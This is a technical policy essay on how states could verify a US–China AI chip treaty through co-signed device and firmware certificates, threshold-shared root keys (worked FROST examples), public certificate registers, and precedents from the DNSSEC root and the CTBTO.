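Devices inside a server often identify themselves through a protocol called SPDM. The *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), from the industry standards group DMTF, allows a device up to eight slots, each of which can hold one complete certificate chain. The first, slot 0, comes filled, and a server builder or the end user may fill others. A device that doesn't support multiple keys uses one key pair per algorithm for all its chains, which is what co-signing needs.

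A chip could carry its maker's certificate chain and up to seven others. The SPDM specification permits this but doesn't require it, and NVIDIA accepts outside certificates on only some products. ISO/IEC also published SPDM as *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026), giving it official international standing that may make it easier for Beijing to accept.

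For Caliptra, the open security block, CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* sets out a default layout:

| Slot | Who fills it |
|---|---|
| 0 | The chipmaker, permanently |
| 1 | Nobody yet |
| 2 | The chip's owner |
| 3 | A tenant who rents the chip |

After enrolling the chip as described earlier, an outside authority writes its own certificate to a slot. The chip accepts only authorised writes, because an attacker could otherwise install false certificates, block the rightful signers or wear out the memory with repeated writes. Caliptra currently recognises three parties that may hold this permission, and the underlying standard provides for at least eight, so there is room for treaty authorities.

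The inspected state might erase the other states' certificates from its chips, but this would achieve little if the verifying state kept copies.

The authorities would also have to agree on which of the chip's keys to certify. Caliptra derives several keys, and some change when the owner adds secret data or installs new firmware. The hardware identity key stays the same, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification allows an owner's authority to certify it.

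The Open Compute Project draft on owner-issued certificates goes further towards co-signing. It allows one device to have several certificate authorities, each with its own root, and lets a verifier choose which certificate the device presents. According to the draft, devices have limited storage, so a device may hold only the bottom certificate of each chain while verifiers get the rest elsewhere. The draft is unfinished, and its sections on discovering a device's keys and on confidential computing are still blank.

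### Co-signing the firmware

Even if three states sign a chip's device key, the chipmaker can still sign firmware that misreports. The states would also have to approve the firmware, which they could do outside the chip or inside it.

Each state could sign its own list of reference values (hashes of approved firmware), kept outside the chip. Before adding a hash, its engineers would read the source code and rebuild the firmware image. The verifying state would accept a report only if the hash of the chip's firmware appeared on every required list. This needs no new hardware, but a chip could still run unapproved firmware when nobody was asking for a report.

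Caliptra closes part of this gap. It keeps a running record of every change to its own firmware since the chip powered on, and a verifier can use the accompanying log to confirm that a particular version never ran. But the record resets after a full restart, so an owner could run forbidden firmware for a week, restart the chip and then produce a clean report. The treaty would have to require frequent reports and an explanation for each restart.

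Caliptra can enforce approval inside the chip by checking a second firmware signature, from a party that CHIPS Alliance calls the owner. Caliptra puts the fingerprint of the owner's key in a certificate, so an outsider can check whose approval the chip requires. On an American chip, the chipmaker could keep the first key and China could hold the second.

This arrangement suits two states better than three. The owner's fingerprint can cover a list of keys, but CHIPS Alliance included the list to let an owner replace old keys, not to require signatures from several owners. A third state would need a modified design or a share of a split key. The protection covers only Caliptra's own firmware, so a treaty would have to extend it to whatever code judges the workload.

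The rules for replacing the second key matter just as much. On the open-source OpenTitan chip, either the chip's creator or the current owner can approve a new owner's keys, according to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*. Under the same rule, an American chipmaker could remove China's key without China's approval. A treaty chip would have to require approval from both the chipmaker and China.

A third method ties the certificate to the firmware. Some device keys depend on a hash of the firmware, so a state that certifies such a key also approves the code. After each update the chip derives a different key that the old certificate doesn't match, so the states would have to certify every chip again. The Open Compute Project points out that the old certificate works again if the owner reinstalls the old firmware, so the states would also need a separate list of withdrawn certificates for firmware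 with known flaws.

Signed lists are probably the better choice for a treaty limited to verification. If China rejects an update, the verifying states stop trusting reports from chips that install it, but the chips keep running. In-chip approval gives stronger evidence but lets a rival block updates. This approach is still milder than an off switch, because firmware with both signatures would still start.

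Both methods would reveal security flaws to foreign reviewers before customers could fix them. If NVIDIA found a flaw, it would have to show the repair to Chinese reviewers while every affected chip was still vulnerable, and their government might exploit the flaw. American reviewers of Huawei's firmware would have the same opportunity. The treaty could allow emergency updates to be installed before review, but a cheating state would then call its malicious update an emergency.

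### Chinese and American algorithms

Co-signing also lets states use different signature algorithms. China's national standard is SM2. American agencies use ECDSA and are moving to ML-DSA, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2024. SM2 and ECDSA both use elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could forge signatures made with either. ML-DSA is designed to resist that, but China began a programme in 2025 to choose its own quantum-resistant algorithms, so it may not adopt ML-DSA.

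| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | Designed to resist quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM2 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | No |
| ECDSA (P-384) | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | No |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | Yes |

The United States and China each have reason to distrust the other's cryptographic standards. The NSA's suspected role in weakening a NIST random number generator makes it hard to persuade China to accept American standards. CHIPS Alliance's threat model for Caliptra assumes that algorithms without NIST approval provide no security. Taken literally, that includes China's SM2 signature algorithm.

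DMTF's specification refers to the Chinese standards for SM2 as well as the American ones for ECDSA and ML-DSA. A device and its verifier agree on which algorithm to use when they connect.

Each authority can easily sign the certificate with its own algorithm. For example, China can use SM2 to sign a certificate for an ECDSA device key, and the chip doesn't need to compute SM2. But the chip then signs its verdict with ECDSA, so China still depends on the American algorithm at the last step.

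To remove that dependence, the chip would need one key per algorithm and would sign every verdict with all of them. The authorities would certify all the keys together, so that nobody could combine keys from different devices. A forger would have to break all the algorithms if the verifier requires every signature to be valid, but only the weakest if one valid signature is enough.

Chip designers already use parallel signatures to hedge against quantum computers, which spares them from having to settle which algorithm is better. Caliptra's certificates carry both an ECDSA and an ML-DSA signature. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* requires support for a similar pair when the chip checks its start-up code. Adding SM2 would take more work, because Caliptra's identity keys support only ECDSA and ML-DSA, and CHIPS Alliance intends companies to adopt Caliptra's code without modification.

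### What chipmakers would have to change

Chipmakers would need space for the certificates. If three states each supplied a chain of three ML-DSA certificates, the keys and signatures alone would take about 65 kilobytes. Storing only the bottom certificate from each state would reduce this to about 22 kilobytes. Either is a small amount of memory, but it has to be protected against unauthorised changes. NVIDIA would also have to accept outside certificates on parts where it now refuses them.

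The production line would need signatures from several authorities. If each authority's system were available 99.5% of the time and the failures were independent, all three would be available 98.5% of the time, and at least one would be unavailable for a total of more than five days a year. The factory could keep making chips and hold them until the signatures arrived, but it would need secure storage and a way to retest them.

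Each signer would also learn how many chips the company made, of what type and when. Without this information, a state could hardly verify compliance with a treaty that limits computing power. But Huawei closely guards its output, which American officials have struggled to estimate, and NVIDIA would be showing its production schedule to the government that backs its main Chinese competitor.

Firmware approval would probably be the largest change. Companies would have to show their source code to foreign reviewers, provide build tools that reproduce the released image exactly, and plan updates around the reviewers' schedule. They might reasonably ask for a deadline for reviews and a ban on sharing the code with competitors in the reviewers' countries, though they could not easily tell whether a foreign government obeyed the ban.

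### What governments would have to accept

Each participating government would need a national signing authority with secure hardware, trained staff and a plan for replacing a stolen key. Many states could do this, since those that issue electronic passports already run something similar. The authority would also need engineers who understand chip production, and few countries without a chip industry have many of them.

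Governments would have to admit their rivals' signers. The United States would have to let Chinese staff and equipment into the places where American chips receive their keys, and China would have to do the same for Americans. Both would have to protect other secrets at those sites while still letting the visitors see what they were certifying. They would also have to exempt the work from their own restrictions, such as American export controls on technical discussions with Huawei.

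Finally, each government would have to accept that the other could halt certification. The treaty could set deadlines, demand reasons and allow provisional certificates, but it couldn't force a state to sign. A state might refuse over a dispute unrelated to chips. The United States has used chip licences as leverage in trade disputes and China has used rare earth exports, so each would have good reason to expect such refusals from the other.

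## Could states share one root key through threshold signing?

Several states could share one root key without any of them holding the whole key. In threshold signing, each holder has a share of the key, and a set number of holders must act together to produce a signature. A verifier checks the result as an ordinary signature against a single public key. The mathematics is well understood for some kinds of signature and still new for others. Threshold signing has the same political problem as co-signing, because if the root can't sign without China, China can stop it from signing.

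### Splitting a key

In 1979, the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way to split a secret. It relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line but one point doesn't. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one other point on the line.

Suppose the key is 7, and the United States, China and Brazil will each hold one share, any two of which are enough. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11, so 13 becomes 2. Real systems use a much larger prime, with 76 digits in one common case. The United States gets *f*(1) = 10, China gets *f*(2) = 2 and Brazil gets *f*(3) = 5.

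Two holders can rebuild the key by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. The weights depend only on who takes part. For the United States and China they are 2 and −1, and 2 × 10 − 1 × 2 = 18, which becomes 7 after subtracting 11. For China and Brazil they are 3 and −2, and 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4, which becomes 7 after adding 11. China learns nothing from its share alone, because each of the eleven possible keys fits exactly one line through its point. For a threshold of three the dealer uses a parabola, and for a threshold of *t* a curve of degree *t* − 1.

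The weakness of this method is that the dealer knows the whole key. According to *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, which describes the method, the holders must trust the dealer to choose good random numbers, keep them secret, and delete them afterwards. Neither the United States nor China would trust the other to be the dealer.

### Making a key that nobody has seen

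In distributed key generation, each holder picks a secret number, and the key is the sum of those numbers. Each holder draws a line that encodes its number and privately sends each other holder one point on that line.

| Who drew the line | Line | Sent to the US | Sent to China | Sent to Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 + *x* | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| China | 6 + 9*x* | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Brazil | 8 + 4*x* | 1 | 5 | 9 |
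| Sum | 7 + 3*x* | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Each holder adds up its own column to get its share. The shares are the same as before, but nobody has written down the bottom line or the number 7.

A dishonest holder could send points that don't lie on one line, and the others need to catch this without seeing the line. The check relies on raising a public number *g* to a secret power, which is easy to do but infeasible to reverse with numbers as large as those used in practice. In this toy example, *g* is 2 and the results are remainders after division by 23. The United States publishes 2^4 = 16 for its secret number and 2^1 = 2 for its slope. China received the point 6, so it checks that 2^6 equals 16 × 2^2. Both come to 18, so the point is valid.

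Multiplying the three published values for the secret numbers gives the public key, 13, which is 2^7. A holder that waited to see the others' values could choose its own to steer the result, so careful protocols make each holder commit to its value in advance and prove that it knows the secret behind it.

### One signature from two holders

FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which suit key sharing because signing uses the private key only in addition and multiplication. An ordinary Schnorr signer with private key *s* and public key *Y* = *g*^*s* picks a random number *r*, called a nonce, and computes *R* = *g*^*r*. The signer hashes *R*, *Y* and the message to get a number *c*, called the challenge, then computes *z* = *r* + *c* × *s* and publishes *R* and *z* as the signature. Anyone can verify the signature by checking that *g*^*z* = *R* × *Y*^*c*.

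Suppose the United States and China sign a certificate together, using the shares above.

1. **Nonce commitments.** Each picks two nonces and publishes *g* raised to each one. The United States picks 3 and 5 and publishes 8 and 9. China picks 6 and 4 and publishes 18 and 16.
2. **Binding.** A hash of the certificate, the public key and all the commitments gives each signer a multiplier for its second nonce. Say the multipliers are 2 and 3. The American nonce becomes 3 + 2 × 5, or 2, and the Chinese nonce becomes 6 + 3 × 4, or 7. These stay secret, but anyone can combine the published values to get *R* = 6.
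3. **Challenge.** Both compute the same hash. Say it gives *c* = 4.
4. **Partial signatures.** Each adds its nonce to its weight × share × challenge. The United States gets 2 + 2 × 10 × 4 = 82, which leaves 5. China gets 7 − 1 × 2 × 4 = −1, which is 10.
5. **Sum.** 5 + 10 = 15, which leaves 4. The signature is *R* = 6 and *z* = 4.
6. **Verification.** 2^4 is 16, and 6 × 13^4 also leaves 16. The signature is valid.

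The key, 7, never appears at any step. The second nonce and its multiplier tie each partial signature to one certificate. Without them, a dishonest holder could open many signing sessions at once and combine the other holders' partial signatures into a signature on something those holders never saw.

A partial signature hides a holder's share only while the nonce stays secret. Anyone who learned that China's combined nonce was 7 could subtract it from 10 and work out that China's share is 2. Connolly and colleagues require holders to delete nonces after one use, because reuse can let other participants recover the key. A government that restored its signing computer from a backup might accidentally reuse a nonce.

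A coordinator collects the partial signatures but learns no secrets. One bad partial signature spoils the result, but the coordinator can find out who sent it by checking each one against its holder's public share. FROST can't show whether a holder that doesn't answer is refusing or offline, so China could refuse to sign and blame a broken cable.

### Who can sign and who can block

As with co-signing, if there are *n* holders and a threshold of *t*, any *n* − *t* + 1 holders can block a signature. If the holders are the United States, China and three other states, any 6 − *t* of them can block.

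| Rule | Can the rest sign without China? | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 5 | Yes | Any three holders |
| Any 4 of 5 | Yes | Any two holders |
| All 5 | No | Any one holder |
| Both powers and 2 of the other 3 | No | Either power, or any two of the others |

The same is true with the United States in China's place. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the three smaller states could also sign without either power. Raising the threshold to four prevents that, but it lets two small states halt the system. China still couldn't stop the other four from certifying chips that exist only on paper. Neither power would accept this if the root was meant to protect each from the other.

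The last row needs a key that is the sum of three parts: one for the United States, one for China, and a third split among the other states so that any two of them can use it. In the toy numbers, the key is 5 + 9 + 4 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The 4 is split into three shares on the line 4 + 2*x*: 6, 8 and 10. Schnorr signing still works because the United States and China each add their own part times the challenge, and two of the other states add their shares times the challenge, multiplied by the usual weights.

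Connolly and colleagues specify FROST only for ordinary Shamir shares, so this version would need its own specification and security proof. The states could avoid that by giving the United States and China two shares each and the other three states one each, and requiring six of the seven shares to sign. If either power refused, the other four states would hold only five shares, while the two powers and any two other states would hold exactly six. Each power would run two FROST participants, and the software wouldn't have to change.

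Any threshold that prevents the other states from signing without China also lets China block signatures by doing nothing. A treaty's designers can't eliminate this veto power, but they can choose who has it and limit what it blocks, for example by using the shared key only for new chips and leaving existing certificates valid.

### One signature or several

Threshold signing and co-signing stop the same forgeries if they have the same rules about who must take part. The difference is that threshold signing produces one joint signature, while co-signing produces a separate signature from each signer.

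| | Co-signing | Threshold signing |
|---|---|---|
| What a verifier checks | One certificate per state, and a rule about which it needs | One signature against one public key |
| Evidence of who signed | In the certificates | Only in logs that the holders keep |
| Algorithms | Each state can use its own | All holders use the same one |
| A necessary signer leaves | Verifiers change their rule | The key can't sign again, and verifiers need a new root |

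FROST's single signature is convenient because it can be an ordinary 64-byte Ed25519 signature, which software that already accepts Ed25519 can check once someone installs the new root's public key. Software that accepts only ECDSA would reject it. Threshold ECDSA exists, but ECDSA signing requires dividing by the nonce, which is much harder when the nonce is split among several signers.

I think the bigger drawback for a treaty is that a threshold signature doesn't show who signed. If inspectors find a false certificate under co-signing, they can see which states' keys were used, and each of those states either signed it or lost control of its key. Under a 3-of-5 threshold root, any of ten groups of three could have produced the signature, and it would look the same whichever group did. The holders could log their partial signatures, but a group that meant to cheat wouldn't, so verifiers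 would have to reject any certificate missing from the log.

### The signer under the root

Splitting the root key among states protects only the root key. If the shared root sits above an ordinary factory intermediate, the chipmaker could still use that intermediate to certify keys that exist only in software, just as it could under a neutral root.

To close the gap, the states would have to split the intermediate's key too, so that nobody could issue a device certificate without them. I would keep the root shares offline and use them to certify the intermediate key, whose shares would sign device certificates every day. If thieves stole enough of the intermediate shares to forge certificates, the root could certify a replacement key.

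Even then, the holders would delay signing without adding a real check unless they had their own witnesses at the factory, as co-signers would. Connolly and colleagues recommend that participants check what they sign, so that they don't become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". Firmware signing, the reference values and the revocation service each use separate keys, and a treaty would have to decide whether to split each one.

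### Keeping pace with chip production

Threshold signing is easily fast enough to keep up with chip production. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that NVIDIA had shipped about 6 million Blackwell GPUs over the previous four quarters. Other companies also make AI chips, and output has been growing, so a deliberately high estimate is 20 million chips a year, or one every 1.6 seconds.

*TALUS* (2026) gives timings for threshold versions of the quantum-resistant ML-DSA. With three signers and no special hardware, the online computation takes 0.68 milliseconds. Each attempt also needs 1.08 milliseconds of preparation, and ML-DSA signers often need several attempts. At ten attempts per signature, 20 million signatures a year would take less than three days of computing.

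Sending messages between capitals takes longer than computing the signature. If a round trip between Beijing and Washington takes a quarter of a second, FROST's two rounds take about half a second. At that rate, the key holders could sign about 63 million certificates a year one at a time, and they can run many signing sessions in parallel.

Availability matters more. If each signer is available 99.5% of the time, as assumed earlier, a 4-of-5 key is unavailable for about two hours a year. Requiring both powers and two other signers raises that to about 3.7 days, nearly all of it because one of the powers is offline.

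Checking would be the slowest part. If an official in each state spent ten seconds comparing each request with the factory records, 20 million chips would take about 28 working years of staff time per state. Software would have to do the comparison, with people reviewing only the mismatches. Holders could also sign a single list of each day's chips, and each chip would carry a short proof that it was on the list. For a list of 100,000 chips, each proof would take 17 hashes, or 544 bytes, but ordinary certificate software wouldn't recognise it.

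### Standards and products

No finished standard covers the threshold root that a treaty would probably want. Connolly and colleagues' FROST specification comes from a research group attached to the internet's standards bodies and is explicitly not a standard. NIST still lists its 2022 notes on threshold Schnorr signatures as a draft. FROST also offers no protection against quantum computers.

*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites researchers to submit threshold versions of standard algorithms, including ECDSA, EdDSA (the family that includes Ed25519) and ML-DSA, whose signatures must pass ordinary verification. NIST aims to collect reference material for public analysis and plans to publish a report in about 2027 that may recommend further processes. Full submissions were due by 19 October 2026, but in mid-October NIST was still talking to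 teams about previews and hadn't confirmed new deadlines for full submissions. By late November it had posted 60 preview proposals.

Brandão and Peralta also warn that NIST plans to disallow quantum-vulnerable signatures by 2035, except in a hybrid with a resistant algorithm. A root created under a treaty in 2027 could easily still be in use then, so ML-DSA matters more than FROST in the long run.

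ML-DSA is hard to share because its signers must keep certain numbers small and discard any attempt that might leak the key. The weights used to combine Shamir shares are often huge in arithmetic with a large prime, which conflicts with the first requirement. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes the compromises in earlier work. One method keeps the weights small but in practice works only for thresholds up to about six. Another masks the large weights with random noise, but its signatures are about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the normal size, so standard verifiers reject them.

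Five holders fit within the first method's limit, though the six-of-seven arrangement above would be exactly at it. *Quorus*, by Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, instead has the parties jointly compute the signing steps on secret inputs. The paper lists shared certificate authorities among the uses that need standard verification. Signatures from *TALUS* also pass unmodified verifiers, but they differ statistically from ordinary ML-DSA signatures by an amount that depends on how many the key has made. This is no concern for a root that signs ten certificates a year, but for a key that signs millions of chips, cryptographers would have to limit the number of signatures and replace the key before it reached that limit. The faster mode of *TALUS* relies on a protected area inside a processor, so states would again have to trust a chipmaker.

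These methods are very young, and a government would want several years of attacks on them before relying on one.

HSM support for threshold signing is also limited. Most commercial HSMs can require several people with smart cards to approve the use of a key, as the internet's root key ceremonies do, but the whole key is still inside one device. To run a threshold protocol, the holder of a key share generally has to load its own code into an HSM that allows this, or keep the share in software, which protects it less.

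Threshold signing is widely used elsewhere. Companies that hold cryptocurrency use it to protect their customers' keys. Smart-ID, an electronic signature service with more than three million users in the Baltic states, splits each user's key between a phone and a server. The closest precedent for a treaty is probably the League of Entropy, a group of companies and universities in several countries that produces public random numbers. Its members have shared a signing key since 2019, and on its faster network they sign about every three seconds. They have also added members without changing the public key. But they sign only a counter, and none of them has the motive to forge signatures that a government would have. No major public certificate authority appears to use threshold signing for its root key.

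### Approving new rules is a separate decision

States might also share the power to decide what rules a chip enforces, which is a political choice, whereas a signature on a device certificate confirms a fact about the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a "quorum of states" could set and update those rules, and that chips could require several states' approval before a large training run.

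In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a few major states or blocs are approvers, and the factory puts their public keys into each chip's security processor. A rule change needs every approver's signature. This prevents some approvers from writing rules against another, but it also means the rules can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. Each firmware version expires after, say, three months, and the chip locks if its owner hasn't installed a newer one.

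Expiry keeps everyone up to date, but an approver that had found a way round the mechanism on its own chips could lock everyone else's by refusing to sign any update. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the current version when the approvers can't agree. With three approvers under majority rule, two could still coerce the third by refusing an extension. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest remote checks on which version each chip runs, although a cheating state could claim that the missing chips were lost in transit.

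The alternative is a vote in which changes pass with *k* of *n* votes, and large states might hold several votes each. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block a change alone, which they put at *n* − *k*. The correct number is *n* − *k* + 1, because if one state holds *n* − *k* votes, the others still have the *k* they need.

Separate signatures suit rule changes better than a shared key. A chip can require all of them for a new rule but only a majority for an extension, whereas threshold signing would need a different shared key for each threshold. Separate signatures also show which states approved a rule.

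### What chipmakers would have to do

Chipmakers would have to connect the production line to signers in several countries. Today a module in the factory can sign a chip's certificate in a fraction of a second, with no outside connection. With a threshold key, the test machine would send each chip's request to the signers, wait for two or more rounds of messages, and check the finished certificate before loading it. A company with several final test sites would need this connection at each one.

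As with co-signing, the chipmaker would have to store chips securely during outages and share production records with the signers. It could also no longer certify a chip alone, even if a customer needed a replacement overnight.

### What governments would have to do

Each holder would have to protect its share for as long as the root was in use. Each backup would give spies another copy to steal, but having too few could leave the root unusable if shares were lost. Under a 4-of-5 rule, permanently losing two shares would make the key unusable. Under the rule that requires both powers, either one could make it unusable by destroying its own share. The treaty should require a successor root to be ready in advance and specify how long old certificates would remain valid.

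The holders can replace a member without changing the public key. They jointly create a new random line that crosses the axis at zero and add its points to their shares. In the example, adding 4*x* turns the shares 10, 2 and 5 into 3, 10 and 6. The key is still 7, but an old share doesn't work with a new one. This also prevents a thief who steals one share this year and another three years later from using them together. To bring in a new state, the holders would issue it a share through a similar joint procedure.

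The old shares still work together, however. If Brazil left the treaty and kept its 5 old shares, and the United States had secretly kept its 10, the two could keep signing under the same public key. Replacing shares is safe only if fewer than the threshold number of old ones remain, and it is very hard to prove that shares were deleted. If a holder left on bad terms, it would be safer to create a new root.

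Finally, each government would need software that it had checked itself. If all the holders ran the same program and it had a backdoor that made nonces predictable, whoever planted it could recover every share from the partial signatures. FROST reduces the danger by mixing the secret share into each nonce, which helps against a poor random number generator but not against a malicious program. The safest arrangement would be for the United States and China to write separate implementations of one public specification and test them against each other. They would first have to agree on the specification, and if they chose threshold ML-DSA, they would be choosing from proposals submitted to an American agency. China might prefer to add a second shared key that used a Chinese algorithm, give shares of it to the same holders, and require signatures from both keys.

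## Could an international body hold the root key?

An international body could hold the root key. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests already does something similar by certifying the keys of measuring stations on its members' territory. But any such body would have to keep the key in some country, employ people whose home governments may pressure them, and take money from the states it checks. No such body exists for AI chips, and neither the United States nor China had publicly proposed one by early December 2026.

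### What "escrow" could mean

People often call this idea key escrow. In ordinary escrow, a third party holds money or documents until the other parties meet agreed conditions. The term has a bad history in cryptography. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip for telephones. Two federal agencies would each keep half of every chip's decryption key so that police with a warrant could listen in. A year later, researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the escrow, and few people bought the phones.

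A treaty body would have no reason to hold decryption keys. It should not hold the chips' device keys either, because anyone who had them could forge the chips' signed verdicts. That leaves four roles that people might mean by escrow.

An international body could hold the whole root key and sign with it. Neither power could then block a certificate, as either could with co-signing or shared keys. But the body could also certify chips that don't exist, so both powers would have to watch it as closely as they would a rival's chipmaker.

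An international body could hold one share of a split key. If each signature required both powers and the body, the body could block a signature but not produce one alone. Brazil played this role in the co-signing example.

An international body could keep backup shares and release them only on agreed conditions, which is the role closest to ordinary escrow. If a fire destroyed China's share, a backup would save the key. But if the conditions also allowed release when China refused to sign, China would lose its veto and would be foolish to deposit a backup. A body with backups of every share could also reconstruct the whole key. To prevent this, each state could encrypt its backup with a password it kept elsewhere, which would still allow recovery after a fire but would not help after a coup.

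Finally, the body could have no signing key and only keep a public register of certified chips.

| Role of the body | What it could do alone | What a thief would gain | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the whole key | Certify, refuse or forge | Unlimited phantom chips | New root, and new certificates for every chip |
| Holds one share | Block signatures, if the rule requires its share | Nothing without other holders' shares | The holders replace their shares |
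| Keeps backup shares | Nothing, if it has too few to sign | The whole key, if the backups are enough to sign and unencrypted | New shares or a new root |
| Keeps a register | Omit or delay entries | A chance to add false entries | Members compare their own copies |

If the root key were stolen after chipmakers had produced 60 million chips under it, a system making 1,000 signatures a second could re-sign all the chips' certificates under a new root in about 17 hours. It would be harder to decide which certificates were genuine, because a thief can put any date on a forgery. A register would settle that for every chip it had listed before the theft.

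### How a public register exposes secret certificates

The register could copy Certificate Transparency, a system that Google engineers designed after the DigiNotar break-in. Until then, a web authority could issue a false certificate and show it only to the victim. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates unless they come with signed promises from public logs to list them. An authority that wants Chrome to accept a false certificate therefore has to submit it to the logs, where the website's owner can find it. In September 2015, Google's staff found in the logs a certificate for google.com that a Symantec subsidiary had issued during a test, without a request from Google.

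These logs are append-only, meaning that the operator can't change or delete an old entry without anyone noticing. Suppose a log lists four chips, A, B, C and D:

1. The operator hashes each entry. It then hashes the results for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two results into a single 32-byte value, called the tree head.
2. The operator signs the tree head and publishes it. Changing any entry would change the head.
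3. To prove that the log includes chip B, the operator supplies the hash of A and the combined hash of C and D. The verifier combines these with the hash of B, and should get the published head.

In a log of 20 million chips, the proof that a given chip is listed takes 25 hashes, or 800 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log begins with all of yesterday's, so nothing has been removed.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show a different one to each audience. The audiences could detect this by comparing log heads, which is awkward on the web because it has billions of users, but easy under a treaty. The American and Chinese delegations could read each other the day's head over the telephone.

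A log would work less well for chips, because no outsider can spot a phantom chip's certificate the way Google spotted a false certificate for its own site. In the earlier fraud with 1,000 software keys, the log would list 100,000 certificates, which would match the production records.

Such a log would still help inspectors, because it fixes the list they sample from. The inspected state could not add a chip or swap a key after learning which entries the inspectors had chosen. Anyone could also see a second certificate for the same serial number.

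The body could log firmware in the same way. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run some of its AI features. It publishes the fingerprint of each software version in an append-only log, and its phones refuse to send data to a server running an unlisted version. Under a treaty, this would stop a chipmaker from quietly signing special firmware for one data centre, though it would not reveal what the listed firmware did.

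### The internet's root key

The closest operating precedent for a root with international oversight is in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers so that nobody can alter them on the way without detection. The chain of signatures leads up to the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .org and .cn, and ends at a single key, the key signing key.

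The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) has managed the top key for the internet's root zone since the zone was first signed in July 2010. In a press release, ICANN (2026) describes itself as a nonprofit public benefit corporation with participants from all over the world. Verisign, an American company, signs the root zone with a second key, which ICANN certifies with the top key about four times a year. The two keys resemble a chipmaker's root and intermediate keys.

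ICANN keeps the key in hardware security modules at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has seven volunteer "crypto officers", drawn from several countries, and at least three must take part before a module will sign. Their smart cards stay in safe deposit boxes there, and the officers carry the keys to the boxes. Another seven volunteers hold cards that can unlock an encrypted backup if five of them cooperate. The first seven backup cardholders, in 2010, included engineers from the United States and China. ICANN publishes the script of each signing ceremony and streams it online, so anyone can check that the staff followed the steps.

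The officers approve the key's use but hold no part of it, and their control is weaker than it looks because ICANN's own staff run the sites. In April 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most travel, staff used the officers' box keys to run a ceremony while the officers watched by video, and certified nine months of Verisign's keys instead of the usual three. That was sensible for the internet, but a rival government could not accept an emergency rule for AI chips that left the host country's residents alone with the key.

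Until 2016, ICANN did this work under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which approved changes to the root zone. The contract lapsed on 1 October 2016, after four American states failed to persuade a judge to stop it. ICANN now answers to a community of companies, engineers, governments and internet users, but it is still a Californian corporation. Families with unpaid judgments against Iran have already asked American courts for control of Iran's top-level domain, .ir, and an appeals court refused in August 2016.

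ICANN has also resisted government pressure, declining Ukraine's 2022 request to have Russia's domains revoked. There is no public sign that any government has tried to make ICANN misuse the signing key. But a forged DNS signature is useful mainly to someone who can already intercept the victim's traffic, so governments have had much less reason to try than they would under an AI treaty.

ICANN has changed the key twice. It planned the first change for October 2017, postponed it when data suggested that many resolvers (the servers that look up names for users) did not yet have the new key, and made the change on 11 October 2018. The second became necessary because of new hardware security modules, according to ICANN, which found that more than 95% of the resolvers reporting data had adopted the new key before the switch. The timetable in IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, from the ICANN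 department that runs the root, shows how slowly this goes:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2025 | ICANN publishes the new key in the root zone |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key takes over |
| 11 January 2027 | ICANN revokes the old key |

The new key took over on schedule. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, relays ICANN's announcement of 15 October that the change was complete. ICANN was still assessing reports that the change had affected some systems. Before the switch, Wessels and Arends's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* had described the process as smooth and predictable, though the two work for Verisign and ICANN and were judging their own project.

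The 21 months of overlap gave resolvers around the world time to adopt the new key. A treaty with a few verifying states could install a new root in days. But resolvers accept the new key automatically because the old one signs it, so a thief with the old key could introduce a new key too. A treaty would need another way to deliver a new key in an emergency, such as through embassies.

### Signed data from a rival's territory

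The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna faces a problem much closer to that of an AI treaty. It collects data from more than 300 stations that monitor for underground, underwater and atmospheric explosions. Host states, including the United States and China, own and operate the stations, and any of these states might want to hide a test. So equipment in tamper-evident housings near the sensors signs the data. The CTBTO runs the certificate authority for the stations' keys and, under the treaty, pays for data authentication.

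This is a working case of an international body as root signer, but it is easier to trust because stations in other countries can check the data. An explosion in one country shakes sensors in many others, and stations abroad recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, although North Korea hosts no stations. If a state forged its own station's data, its neighbours' records would contradict it. Other chips would have no records that could expose a forged compliance verdict.

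Signing data also doesn't force the host country to send it. After an explosion at a Russian naval test range in August 2019, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting within days. Russian officials said that sending the data was voluntary because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force. An AI treaty would have to treat missing data as a failed check.

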